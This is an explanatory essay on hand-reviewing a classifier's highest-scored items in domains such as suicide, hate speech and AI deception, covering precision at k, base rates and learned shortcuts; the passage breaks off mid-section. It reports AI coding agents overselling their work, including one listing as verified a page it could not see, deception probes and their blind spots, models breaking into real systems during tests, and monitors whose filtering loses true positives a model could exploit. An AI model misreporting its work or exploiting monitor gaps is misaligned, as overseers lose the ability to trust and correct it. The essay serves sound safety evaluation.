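# Reading a classifier's highest-scored items by hand: what the review can and cannot show in sensitive domains

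## What a top-scored review is and why people do it

A top-scored review is a check on a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories. A person reads the items the classifier scored highest and judges each one. Researchers and platform staff use the method mostly on classifiers that search large collections for something rare and serious, such as suicidal messages, hate speech, abuse, or deception by an AI system.

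Suppose a messaging service has a million messages from one day and a classifier for suicidal intent. The classifier scores each message, and the service sorts the messages by score. A reviewer reads the 100 highest-scored messages, decides whether each writer really expresses an intention to die, and records her answers. If she is careful, she also records what the false alarms were, such as a song lyric, a joke about an exam, or a nurse asking how to help a patient. After an hour or two she has a count, say 80 real cases out of 100, and an impression of which kinds of messages score highest.

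Reviewers usually need to see some of the conversation around a message to judge it. *CST* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for sorting web discussions by risk, gives the example of the reply "I agree." The reply can endorse a demand that someone leave a group, or it can support the person who objects to the demand. A reviewer who sees only those two words has to guess which is meant.

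### Scores, thresholds and the four outcomes

The classifier ranks items by score. Scores often run from 0 to 1, like probabilities, but a score of 0.9 need not mean that nine in ten such messages are suicidal. To turn the ranking into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold, and the system flags items that score above it. A flagged message is a true positive if it is suicidal and a false positive, or false alarm, if it is not. An unflagged message is a false negative, or missed case, if it is suicidal and a true negative if it is not.

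Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly positive, and recall is the share of truly positive items that the system flags. Raising the threshold for flagging usually improves precision and lowers recall, and even a small increase can lower recall a lot. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes, simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input, on records of AI agents at work. The probe for falsification ranked records very well, with an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores above a randomly chosen negative. When the threshold was set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe detected 56.8% of the records that contained falsification. When it was set to give false alarms on 1%, the probe detected 18.9%.

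The base rate is the share of all items that are truly positive. When it is low, a classifier can have poor precision even if its error rates look excellent. Suppose 1,000 of the million messages are suicidal, a base rate of 0.1%, and the classifier flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Suicidal | Not suicidal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 989,010 | 989,110 |
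| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 900 / 10,890, or about 8%, so roughly eleven of every twelve flagged messages are false alarms. The classifier labels about 99% of all messages correctly, but that figure is not very informative, because a program that flagged nothing would label about 99.9% correctly.

In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and false-alarm rate *f* (the share of non-suicidal messages that the system flags),

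precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

With recall *r* at 90% and the false-alarm rate *f* at 1%, the same classifier has a precision of 91% when one message in ten is suicidal, 48% when one in a hundred is, and 8% when one in a thousand is. To reach even 50% precision at the lowest base rate with the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

Real base rates can be lower than one in a thousand. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. At that base rate, the same imaginary classifier has a precision of about 4%. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease and accepts some false positives to get useful recall. Precision is even lower for rarer targets. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters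 in Conversational Systems?* (2026) describes an audit of word lists meant to find users mistreating a chatbot. The list for hate matched 0.010% of users' messages, and only 1.3% of the matches that the researchers checked were correct.

In the worked example, 8% of all 10,890 flagged messages are real cases. The share among the 100 highest-scored messages, called precision at k, can be far higher, so a reviewer may well count 80 real cases out of 100 with the same classifier.

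### What makes a domain sensitive

Domains such as suicide or abuse are difficult because positive cases are rare, false positives and false negatives both hurt people, experts dispute the definitions, and few people are allowed to read the content. A low base rate alone does not make a domain sensitive, since a camera that looks for cracked bottles on a production line faces one too.

False alarms can harm the people who are flagged. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes software that scans what American pupils write on school accounts. In Tennessee, officers arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke in a chat with classmates, and her mother says she was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell. In Lawrence, Kansas, the monitoring company Gaggle sent the school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds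 of them to be nonissues, including over 200 from homework. The same officials credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, so switching it off would also carry risks.

Inaction after a flag can be just as serious. In June 2025, OpenAI's misuse detection flagged a ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press in *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the activity did not meet its threshold for a referral. It banned the account. About eight months later, police allege, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). The system did flag the account, so this was not a missed case as defined above. People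 now question the decision not to refer it to the police, though nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings.

Reviewers can also disagree about what counts. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had three trained native speakers label each of 540,000 tweets for hate. Agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Clinical training does not remove the problem. In *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records*, a psychiatrist had to help settle when chronic substance abuse counts as intentional self-harm.

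The last constraint is access. Most messages about suicide are private, and reading many of them wears people down. Even public material comes with restrictions. Under Twitter's terms of service, Tonneau and colleagues could share their labels and the classifiers' scores but not the text of the tweets. An outsider who doubts a reviewer's verdict often can't read the item to check it.

### Why reviewers start at the top

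The most obvious reason to read the top-scored messages is that it finds rare cases much faster than random sampling. About one in 1,000 of the million messages is suicidal, so if the reviewer drew her 100 messages at random, nine times out of ten she would find no suicidal messages. To collect 80 real cases this way, she would have to read about 80,000 messages. At 100 short messages an hour, the pace that Tonneau and colleagues assume for moderators, that would take 800 hours, compared with one hour at the top of the list.

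The pattern is much the same in real collections. Tonneau and colleagues estimate that 0.29% of tweets on the day they studied were hateful, and that about half of those were in the top 3.2% of scores. Someone reading down to that point would find hateful tweets roughly sixteen times as often as someone reading at random. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. One would expect a higher base rate there than on a general service. Clinicians read 600 randomly drawn conversations and confirmed suicidal or self-harm content in six. A language model judge had flagged those six and five others, a precision of 54.5%. Clinicians had to read 600 conversations to get that estimate, and it still rests on only eleven flagged ones.

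Such people are scarce, so they spend their time on cases that already look suspicious. In the main part of the same audit, the judge flagged 576 of 10,000 conversations from September 2025. Ash's safety classifier had already detected 300 of these. Clinicians, who could hardly have read all 10,000 conversations, read the remaining 276 and confirmed 45.

*Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is an early example of a system designed around this reasoning. It reports that in South Korea, one official and fewer than a thousand volunteers handled harmful posts about suicide. It proposes that a model sort posts into five categories: illegal, harmful, potentially harmful, harmless, and unrelated to suicide. A moderator, such as a clinician, would read only posts in the first three categories and decide whether to report each one to the police, report it to the site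 that hosts it, or leave it alone. The paper argues that reading everything would exhaust moderators, since most online content has nothing to do with suicide, and that confirming a model's label strains them less than searching from scratch.

The proposal sorts posts into categories instead of ranking them, but as in a top-scored review, people read only what the model passes to them. If the model files an illegal post under "harmless", no moderator sees it. Park and colleagues built and tested only the classifier and left the complete system to later work, so they have no figures on how often that would happen in use. They assembled their test data in the same way, using a language model's preliminary sorting to pick 196 of some 32,700 posts for the medical experts to label.

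Starting at the top also makes sense because moderators act on those items first. Tonneau and colleagues simulated how large platforms work, with moderators taking the highest-scored posts and moving down the list until their hours run out. Their ranking combined the hate score with early likes and shares, so that widely seen posts came sooner. In the simulation, the staffing that Twitter reported was enough to prevent about a quarter of users' exposure to hate, measured by engagement. When moderators work this way, an error at rank 50 leads to a decision about somebody's post that day, rather than to a missed case as it would at rank 500,000. A manager with only one afternoon for checking therefore has good reason to check the top.

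Reading in strict score order can waste time, though, because the highest-scored messages in a discussion tend to repeat one another, as Wang and colleagues point out. When they grouped related messages and took the top of each group in turn, they recovered up to 3.3 percentage points more of the harmful messages with the same amount of reading. The gain is modest, and the grouped reading still relies on the scores, but the result suggests that the top 100 messages may contain much less information than 100 messages that don't repeat one another.

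### Three questions for one reading

A reviewer reading 100 flagged messages may want to know whether they were flagged correctly, what the classifier responded to, or whether the classifier's target matches what people mean by "suicidal". One reading can provide evidence on all three questions, but answering one doesn't answer the others.

The first is the simplest, since it needs only a yes or no for each item. The second concerns learned cues, which are features of the input that raise the score whether or not they belong to the target. One former student in Lawrence told Lurye that the software flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because the essay contained the words "mental health". In *HateDay*, an earlier study of tweets from the same day, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) read the top-scored tweets that were neither hateful nor offensive and found that many only quoted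 or mentioned hate speech. Mistakes like these make a cue visible, but marking an item correct doesn't show why it scored highly. For example, a message may be truly suicidal but rank at the top because it contains a helpline number.

*Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) gives a clear example for the third question. A psychiatrist rated the severity of 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide on four levels, from indirect indicators to an attempt. Commercial moderation services separated the more severe posts from the less severe ones well, with an F1 of 0.860 (F1 combines precision and recall into one number, at best 1). For sorting posts into all four levels, the average F1 was 0.395, and the services put too many posts in the most severe category. A reviewer who asked only whether each post was about suicide could approve nearly all of them and miss these errors in severity.

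The third question also has to come before the first, because a reviewer needs a definition to judge whether the classifier is right. Earlier work mostly tried to detect danger to a post's author, whereas Park and colleagues want to detect danger to its readers. A post that encourages strangers to kill themselves, written by someone who is in no danger, is a true positive for the Korean classifier but a false alarm for one that looks for authors at risk.

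### Two neighbouring practices

Error analysis on labelled data resembles a top-scored review, except that the correct labels are already known. *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018) contains a typical example, in which the researchers read the annotated sentences that the classifier got wrong. The sentences it wrongly flagged often contained common offensive words used without hateful intent. The hateful sentences it missed often depended on context or background knowledge, such as what it means to call the Holocaust a hoax. Someone who reads only the top of an unlabelled list can find the wrongly flagged sentences but not the missed ones, because those are further down.

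Routine review of alerts has a different purpose, which is to decide what to do about one person at a time. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets an adult name someone whom the company may notify if the user seems to be in serious danger of self-harm. An automated system flags the case, and a small trained team reviews it before any notification goes out, aiming to do so in under an hour. At that stage, the reviewers don't need to judge how well the detector works in general, and they need do nothing more with a false alarm once they have closed it.

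Their records can still serve as evidence later if somebody keeps them and lets others see them. The Lawrence figure of almost two-thirds nonissues comes from a log in which school officials recorded a verdict on each alert. The Associated Press obtained the log through a public records request. It shows how often officials dismissed an alert, but not how many threats never triggered one.

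## What the share of correct items at the top measures

A reviewer who reads the 100 highest-scored messages and counts the real cases has measured precision at k, with k equal to 100. If *yᵢ* is 1 when the message at rank *i* is truly positive and 0 when it isn't, then

precision at *k* = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *yₖ*) / *k*.

Suppose she finds 95 real cases, so precision at 100 is 95%. This figure describes only 100 messages out of a million, so it doesn't measure the classifier's overall performance.

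### When 95 out of 100 needs an interval

If the reviewer read all 100 messages, the figure is exact for that batch, apart from any mistakes she made in reading. It doesn't need a confidence interval, because she didn't estimate it from a sample of the 100.

She does need an interval if she wants to predict the precision of future batches, or if she read only a random sample of the items she is describing, such as 100 of the top 2,000. A common choice is the Wilson interval. For a share *p* among *n* items, its two ends are

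(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 100 this comes to 0.933 ± 0.045, or about 89% to 98%. The simpler textbook interval, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), works badly near 100%. If all 100 messages were real cases it would have no width at all, while the Wilson interval would run from about 96% to 100%.

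The interval is valid only if each message had the same chance of being a real case, independently of the others. Drawing the 100 messages at random from the top 2,000 meets this condition. To predict tomorrow's batch, the reviewer also has to assume that tomorrow's messages resemble today's, that nobody changes the classifier, and that the volume stays about the same. If the volume drops to 100,000 messages and one in 1,000 is suicidal, there will be about 100 real cases, and the classifier could reach 95% again only by ranking nearly all of them above every other message.

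High-scored messages often repeat one another, which also breaks the assumption of independence. In an extreme case, the 100 messages might be 20 texts, each copied by five people, and 19 of those texts might be real cases. The share is still 95%, but the reviewer has only 20 independent observations, so the Wilson interval widens to about 76% to 99%.

### Two classifiers with the same top 100

Suppose two classifiers score the same million messages, 1,000 of them suicidal, and rank the same 100 messages highest. The reviewer confirms 95 of these. Classifier A's next 1,900 messages include 800 more real cases, while classifier B's include 100.

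| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases in the top 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Real cases in the next 1,900 | 800 | 100 |
| Precision at 2,000 | 44.75% | 9.75% |
| Recall at 2,000 | 89.5% | 19.5% |
| Real cases below rank 2,000 | 105 | 805 |

If the service flags the top 2,000 messages, classifier B misses 805 suicidal messages and classifier A misses 105. The reviewer can't tell the classifiers apart, because she reads the same 100 messages in both cases. This could happen if both classifiers rank outright statements of wanting to die highest, but only A also detects messages from people who say goodbye without naming what they plan.

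Precision and recall at the same k are related by

recall at *k* = *k* × precision at *k* / *N*,

where *N* is the number of real cases in the whole collection. At rank 100, both classifiers have a recall of 9.5%, and even a flawless top 100 would have a recall of only 10%. The reviewer doesn't know *N*, though, and reading the top can't supply it. To estimate it, she would have to sample messages from further down.

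*N* also caps precision at k. If a collection contains only 50 real cases, precision at 100 can't exceed 50%, however good the classifier is. This can happen in practice when the target is rare. The random sample of 600 conversations with the chatbot Ash contained only six confirmed cases, so even a perfect ranking of the sample would have had a precision at 100 of 6%.

### Why the top looks better than the rest

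Precision among the highest-scored items is usually higher than precision at the threshold a service uses. If the scores are at all informative, real cases become rarer further down the list. Precision at the threshold is calculated over every item above it, including the doubtful ones just above it.

The share of real cases can be far lower in the rest of the flagged items than at the top. In the earlier worked example, 80 of the top 100 messages were real cases, but only 820 (7.6%) of the other 10,790 flagged messages were. A manager who applied the 80% figure to all 10,890 flagged messages would expect about 2,200 false alarms and get 9,990.

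A reviewer who has no information about the lower ranks should expect a smaller share of correct items there than at the top. But the opposite can happen. For example, if thousands of people quote a song lyric about suicide on the same day, those quotes could fill the top ranks with false alarms while most of the messages below them are real.

Precision at k doesn't show whether the scores are calibrated either. A score is calibrated if, among messages that score about 0.9, about 90% are real cases, and likewise at every other level. Precision at k depends only on the order of the messages. If an engineer squared every score, 0.9 would become 0.81 and 0.5 would become 0.25, but the same 100 messages would stay at the top and precision at 100 would still be 95%. At most one of the two sets of scores can be calibrated. A reviewer who notes the scores of the 100 messages can check calibration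 in that narrow range, say between 0.98 and 1, but this doesn't help a colleague decide what to do with a message that scores 0.6.

Differences between groups of people are also easy to miss. Suppose 90 of the top 100 messages are in English and 10 are in Spanish, and the reviewer confirms 88 of the English ones and 7 of the Spanish ones. The overall figure is 95%, but it is 98% for English and 70% for Spanish. With only ten Spanish messages, the Wilson interval for future batches runs from about 40% to 89%, so she can conclude little about Spanish except that it should be investigated. Worse, if the classifier fails to recognise suicidal messages in a third language, it will give them low scores, so none of them will appear in the top 100 and the failure won't affect the overall figure.

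### When it is the right figure

Precision at k is still a useful metric when a team can review only a fixed number of items. Suppose a crisis team can read 100 messages a day and nobody will act on any message ranked lower. The team needs to know what share of the messages it reads comes from people in danger, and precision at 100 measures that share. Classifiers A and B are equally useful to this team because both lead it to the same 95 people.

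Recall doesn't add anything to this comparison. The team's capacity fixes k and the collection fixes *N*, so recall at k is precision at k multiplied by a constant, and the classifier with the higher precision at 100 also has the higher recall at 100. Recall still matters for the staffing decision of whether 100 messages a day is enough.

The argument holds only while the cutoff stays where it is. If the team doubles in size, or the service starts sending automatic messages to everyone above a lower threshold, the old figure no longer describes the people affected. The argument also fails if anyone treats the absence of a flag as a sign that a person is safe, because with a fixed capacity of 100, 905 of the 1,000 suicidal messages go unread under either classifier. The metric also counts every real case equally, so a team that cares most about immediate danger would have to define "real case"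 more narrowly before counting.

A bad result at the top is more conclusive than a good one, which only rules out faults that show up among the highest scores. If the collection contains at least 100 real cases and the reviewer confirms only 20 of the top 100, she can conclude without reading further that the classifier either ranks false alarms above real cases or detects something other than what she has in mind. Somebody should fix either fault before the system is used.

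### Checks that cover only flagged cases

Many teams repeat the review and use the false alarms they find to improve the classifier. This can greatly raise precision without showing them what the classifier misses.

For example, the research lab Transluce published a careful study in August 2026 of how often AI coding agents misbehave in real use. Transluce collected 8,600 sessions from a public dataset and its own internal traffic. One behaviour it measured was overselling, in which an agent leads the user to believe that its work is more complete or better tested than the evidence supports. A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged each session against a written rubric. It recorded whether overselling was present, whether that was a tough call, and whether the case was severe, meaning flagrant or seriously consequential. In one session, an agent listed a navigation link as verified although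 the page was behind a login and the agent couldn't see it. The rubric treats this as overselling, but as a tough call and not severe.

The researchers particularly wanted to avoid false alarms among the severe cases. They ran the rubric on 100 random sessions, spot-checked those the judge called severe, and rewrote the rubric in response. After several rounds, they had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, write the strongest case that the behaviour was absent from each severe session and then decide whether to overturn the verdict. They read the disagreements and revised the rubric again. They also compared the judge's verdicts with a small set of sessions they had labelled by hand.

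The spot checks and the second model both started from sessions that the judge had already rated severe, so they could remove sessions from that group but couldn't add ones the judge had missed. Rewriting the rubric might bring in some missed cases, but it might also push out real ones, and reviewers would be unlikely to notice because they no longer see sessions that drop out of the severe group. Only the hand-labelled set could expose missed cases directly, and a small set can't contain many of them if it resembles ordinary use. If about 2% of sessions are severe, 100 random sessions contain about two severe ones.

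Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. To get from a figure like this to the true rate, one needs both kinds of error:

true rate = flagged rate × precision / recall.

If every severe verdict is correct and the judge catches 90% of severe cases, the true rate is 2.0%. If it catches half, the true rate is 3.6%, and if it catches a quarter, 7.2%. The checks on severe verdicts make high precision more believable, but they can't show which of these rates is right. Transluce also reports that its judges had trouble with lies of omission, which require checking a whole transcript, and that it counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone could prove it. Both suggest that 1.8% is more likely to be too low than too high, though any false alarms that the checks missed would have raised it.

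When someone measures how many true positives a second check loses, the number can be large. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, describes automated monitoring of how its staff use them. A second stage filters what the first stage flagged, and researchers then read around 50 of the remaining records a week. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the second stage cut false positives by a factor of about 185, but in two cases also lost most of the true positives.

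As an invented example, suppose the first stage flags 1,850 false alarms and 20 real cases, a precision of about 1%. The second stage leaves 10 false alarms and 8 real cases, a precision of 44%. The reader gets a much more precise list, but it is missing 12 of the 20 real cases. The second stage may still be worth using, because at 50 records a week nobody could read all 1,870 before they were badly out of date. thezvi considers random losses probably tolerable and worries more about losses that follow a pattern, which a model could learn to exploit.

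### Sixty-two conversations out of 133 million exchanges

The same Anthropic report includes a case where the final review by hand found nothing concerning. Anthropic uses classifiers to block its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered roughly 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so there was no list of flagged conversations to review.

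Anthropic went back to the raw transcripts and had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message that a person had sent in that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers so that the company can fix the weakness. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

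The result for these 62 transcripts needs no confidence interval because staff read every one. Unless they misjudged some, none contained clear misuse, so the retrospective scan's precision for clear misuse in that group was zero.

The absence of misuse in the 62 conversations is informative about the rest because Claude Sonnet 5 had searched every conversation and these were among the most suspicious. In a random sample of 62, the same result would have been compatible with misuse in nearly 5% of all conversations. How much the result implies therefore depends almost entirely on how well the scan detects misuse. Suppose there were three real attempts at misuse, and the scan had a 90% chance of flagging each one independently. The chance of missing all three would be one in 1,000. With a 50% chance of flagging each, it would be one in eight, and with a 20% chance, about one in two. Reading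 the 62 can't show which of these detection rates is closest to the truth. Assuming independence also understates the chance of missing all three, because if people disguise their requests in the same way, the scan would tend to miss all of them.

Staff left 348 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts unread, and a random sample of 30 with no concerning transcripts is statistically compatible with up to about 34 concerning ones among the 378. One would normally expect very few, because these people's job was to write harmful requests. But The Next Web also reports that Anthropic admitted a malicious person could probably have got work at one of its vendors before April 2026, including in a red-teaming role. That person would have had a good excuse for the kind of conversations that staff mostly set aside.

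Anthropic concludes that the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Their length is evidence that doesn't depend on the scan's recall, but it isn't conclusive either. Writing about biological risk more generally, thezvi argues that a single exchange could help a great deal if the person is stuck on one particular step.

The episode also shows that no review of a classifier's output can reveal items the classifier never scored. Before Anthropic discovered the gap, a reviewer could have read the highest-scored conversations from its ordinary traffic, found nearly all of them correct, and not known that 133 million exchanges had never received a score. A recall estimate based only on scored conversations would have missed them too. Anthropic wrote that the discovery implies an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown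 to us". It also revised its assessment of the risk in February 2026 from very low to low, despite the clean reading.

Something similar happened when Anthropic searched for cases where its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Its first review left out a set of transcripts in which models also had internet access (Anthropic, 2026). Staff noticed the omission only in August, while collecting records for the outside evaluator METR, and found a fourth incident in that set. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that it works, but a search that finds only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen.

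## How the top of the list exposes the cues a classifier has learned

A reviewer who reads the 100 highest-scored messages may notice that half of them contain a helpline number, or that nearly all of them use the word "suicide". Such patterns are evidence of which cues the classifier has learned, since the features that raise scores most tend to be common among the highest-scored messages.

### How cues add up to a score

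Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, gives each feature of a message a weight. It adds the weights of the features that are present to a fixed starting value, the intercept, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−total)).

A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and each extra point multiplies the estimated odds that the message is suicidal by about 2.7.

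Suppose the intercept is −4. A message gets +2 if it names suicide, +3 if it contains a crisis-line number, +1.5 if the writer makes a statement about herself, and +0.5 if it contains a farewell.

| Message | Features present | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A charity's notice about its helpline | names suicide, crisis-line number | 1 | 0.73 |
| An explicit disclosure with a goodbye | names suicide, statement about herself, farewell | 0 | 0.50 |
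| A quiet disclosure with a goodbye but without the word | statement about herself, farewell | −2 | 0.12 |

The charity's notice outranks both people in danger. A reviewer who reads everything above 0.7 will see the notice and neither disclosure.

A classifier could easily learn such weights. Suppose most of the suicidal messages in its training data came from people who had already talked to a moderator and were quoting the number the moderator gave them. The number would then predict suicidal messages well in that data, and the learning algorithm would give it a large weight. A cue that correlates with the target in the data but isn't part of the target is called a shortcut.

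Most current classifiers are neural networks, which build their own features and can combine them in complicated ways. The last step is usually still a weighted sum, and the deception probes discussed below are mostly logistic regressions on a language model's activations. But a reviewer can't look up the weight on a cue such as a crisis-line number, so they have to infer the cue from the highest-scored items.

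### What collects at the top

A very high score requires several strong cues in the same message, or one cue repeated many times. A message in which someone writes about herself, names suicide, says goodbye and copies the crisis-line number gets a total of 3 and a score of 0.95. If the classifier counts every occurrence of a word, an article that names suicide four times gets a total of 4 and a score of 0.98, even if it contains no other cue. Explicit, stereotyped and long messages are therefore more common at the top than among suicidal messages in general. Copies of a text get the same score, so a notice that 300 people forward can fill 300 neighbouring ranks.

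The top of the list can also include inputs unlike anything in the training data. A weighted sum has no upper limit, so a directory of 30 crisis lines would get a total of at least 86, even if no training message contained more than two numbers. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found a greyed-out image in one public collection of chest X-rays and an X-ray of a skull, annotated with lung diseases, in another. A classifier will still score such an image, but its training provides no reason to trust that score. If the score is high, a reviewer will find the image quickly.

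Reading the top of the list doesn't reveal the quiet disclosure at 0.12 or any cue that lowers scores. Suppose the training data included many harmless school essays about suicide, and the classifier learned a weight of −2 for mentions of homework. A pupil's explicit disclosure that also mentions her homework would then score 0.12 instead of 0.50. The reviewer can't discover this weight by reading the top of the list, because it keeps messages from appearing there.

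### Wrong items that betray a cue

False alarms are the easiest items to learn from, because the reviewer can look for what they have in common with real cases. A few charity notices among the top 100 would be enough to make her suspect that the classifier is using helpline numbers as a cue.

The social network Bluesky, for example, publishes its moderation labels, and *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed those on 10.6 million posts from 2025. About 10,000 of the labels were for self-harm, and half of these appeared within about ten seconds of the post. According to Bluesky's transparency report, people apply 8% of labels by hand. Under rules Bluesky published in 2024, a commercial image classifier scores each picture, and a self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers the label. The pictures that get an automatic self-harm label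 are therefore, in effect, the top of a list ranked by score.

The researchers used software to group the labelled posts by similarity and a language model to describe each group, partly to spare people from looking at the images. Many of the self-harm posts showed or discussed cutting. But in one group, people had shared an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back to protest the erasure of the history of slavery. The likely cue is scarred skin, which also appears in pictures of self-injury. The researchers also found body art that resembles self-harm in a sample of posts whose labels they disagreed with. Under the published rules, the classifier scores only the image, so a caption about slavery could not have lowered the score.

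A precision figure can hide such a cue. In the same study, annotators judged 91.9% of 111 posts labeled as self-harm to be unsafe. They counted a label as correct if the post was unsafe for any reason, so an annotator who found the 1863 photograph too graphic would have counted its self-harm label as correct. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to check whether the post shows self-harm specifically.

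Labelled posts couldn't reveal evidence that the rules ignored, so the researchers looked at unlabelled ones. They took 336 labelled posts with images, covering sexual content, graphic content and self-harm, and found the most similar unlabelled post for each. Annotators judged 36 of the unlabelled posts unsafe, although neither Bluesky nor the researchers' rerun of its rules had flagged them. For 14 of the 36, the image classifier had given high scores to categories that the rules don't use, such as one for generally suggestive images.

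False alarms have also raised doubts about what deception probes detect. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, began with a standard probe. To train it, researchers tell a language model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person, then feed it the same factual statement in both cases, so the two classes of training data differ only in the instruction. They discard the activations for the last few words so that the probe can't learn from how the statement ends.

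When the researchers read individual responses, they saw that this probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson with instructions to protect the company's reputation. In the scenario, an airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The researchers suggest that the probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This guess is based on a few examples, but it is specific enough for others to test.

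They also trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, factual statements, layers of the model and selections of words. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and 71.0% in a repeat on a larger model. The choice of facts explained only 2.5%. On one set of lies about facts the model knew, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374, so it ranked truthful answers above lies more often than the reverse. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure reached 0.697. The researchers picked that probe because it did best on this set, which inflates its score slightly. However, when they randomly split the data in half ten times, the same probe did best on the first half in nine of the splits.

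Two probes can therefore both be called "deception detectors" and rank quite different responses highest. The instructions used to train a probe only roughly predict which responses those will be. The researchers built a test set for each of 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing or forgery, and the probe trained for that kind was among the best three on only eight of the test sets.

### Right items flagged for the wrong reason

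A reviewer is much less likely to notice a shortcut when the flagged items are correct. In the small example, the suicidal person who quotes the crisis-line number scores 0.95, but she would have scored 0.50 without it. With a threshold of 0.7, the service would find her only because she quoted the number.

The best-known example involves pneumothorax, a collapsed lung in which air has leaked into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a classifier trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87, which matched published results. A radiologist then labelled which test images showed drains. The classifier had an AUROC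 of 0.94 and precision of 90% for cases with a drain, but only 0.77 and 60% for cases without one.

About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a chest drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated. The classifier did worse on untreated cases, which a hospital would most want it to find because they can be fatal, while treated cases are usually harmless.

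A review of only the highest-scored X-rays would probably have missed this, because an X-ray with a drain and a collapsed lung is a true positive and nothing about it looks wrong. The images already had reference labels, so the radiologist could read both the false positives and the false negatives, and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain. Someone with only a ranked list would have had to notice that nearly every correct image contained a drain, and then ask whether that was typical of the disease.

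The problem has persisted since that generation of classifiers. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) tested eight large pretrained image models on 4,758 chest X-rays, half of them with a pneumothorax. A chest tube was present in 1,753 of the 2,379 positive images and 266 of the 2,379 negative ones. A program that detected only chest tubes would therefore identify pneumothorax with 74% recall and 87% precision.

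The researchers looked at the smallest pneumothoraces, which are the hardest to see. They first left the pretrained models unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top. Among images with a tube, recall reached 96.7% and 95.6% for two of the models. Among images without a tube, all eight models did no better than guessing. Training the whole model on the task helped, but the two results that the researchers single out as improvements were only 72.0% and 58.6%. A model that flagged every tube would also have high recall among images with tubes, so it would help to know how often the models flagged the 266 healthy lungs with tubes.

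Pedersen and colleagues found a smaller gap in MedCLIP, a medical image model, whose AUROC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. They don't consider the model free of shortcuts, and their drain labels were imperfect. For images without a pneumothorax, the labels came from another classifier, which had missed a small drain in three of the five images they checked. Such errors mix the two groups and can make a real gap look smaller.

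### Instructed lies and spontaneous ones

In the X-ray studies, the shortcut is a visible object. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a study of lie detectors by Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), it is harder to tell what the shortcut is, or whether there is one. Their detector is a logistic regression on a language model's activations. They tested it on scenarios in which the model has awkward information, such as that a security breach has exposed guests' data, and a user asks a question to which that information is relevant. Another model labeled each response truthful or deceptive.

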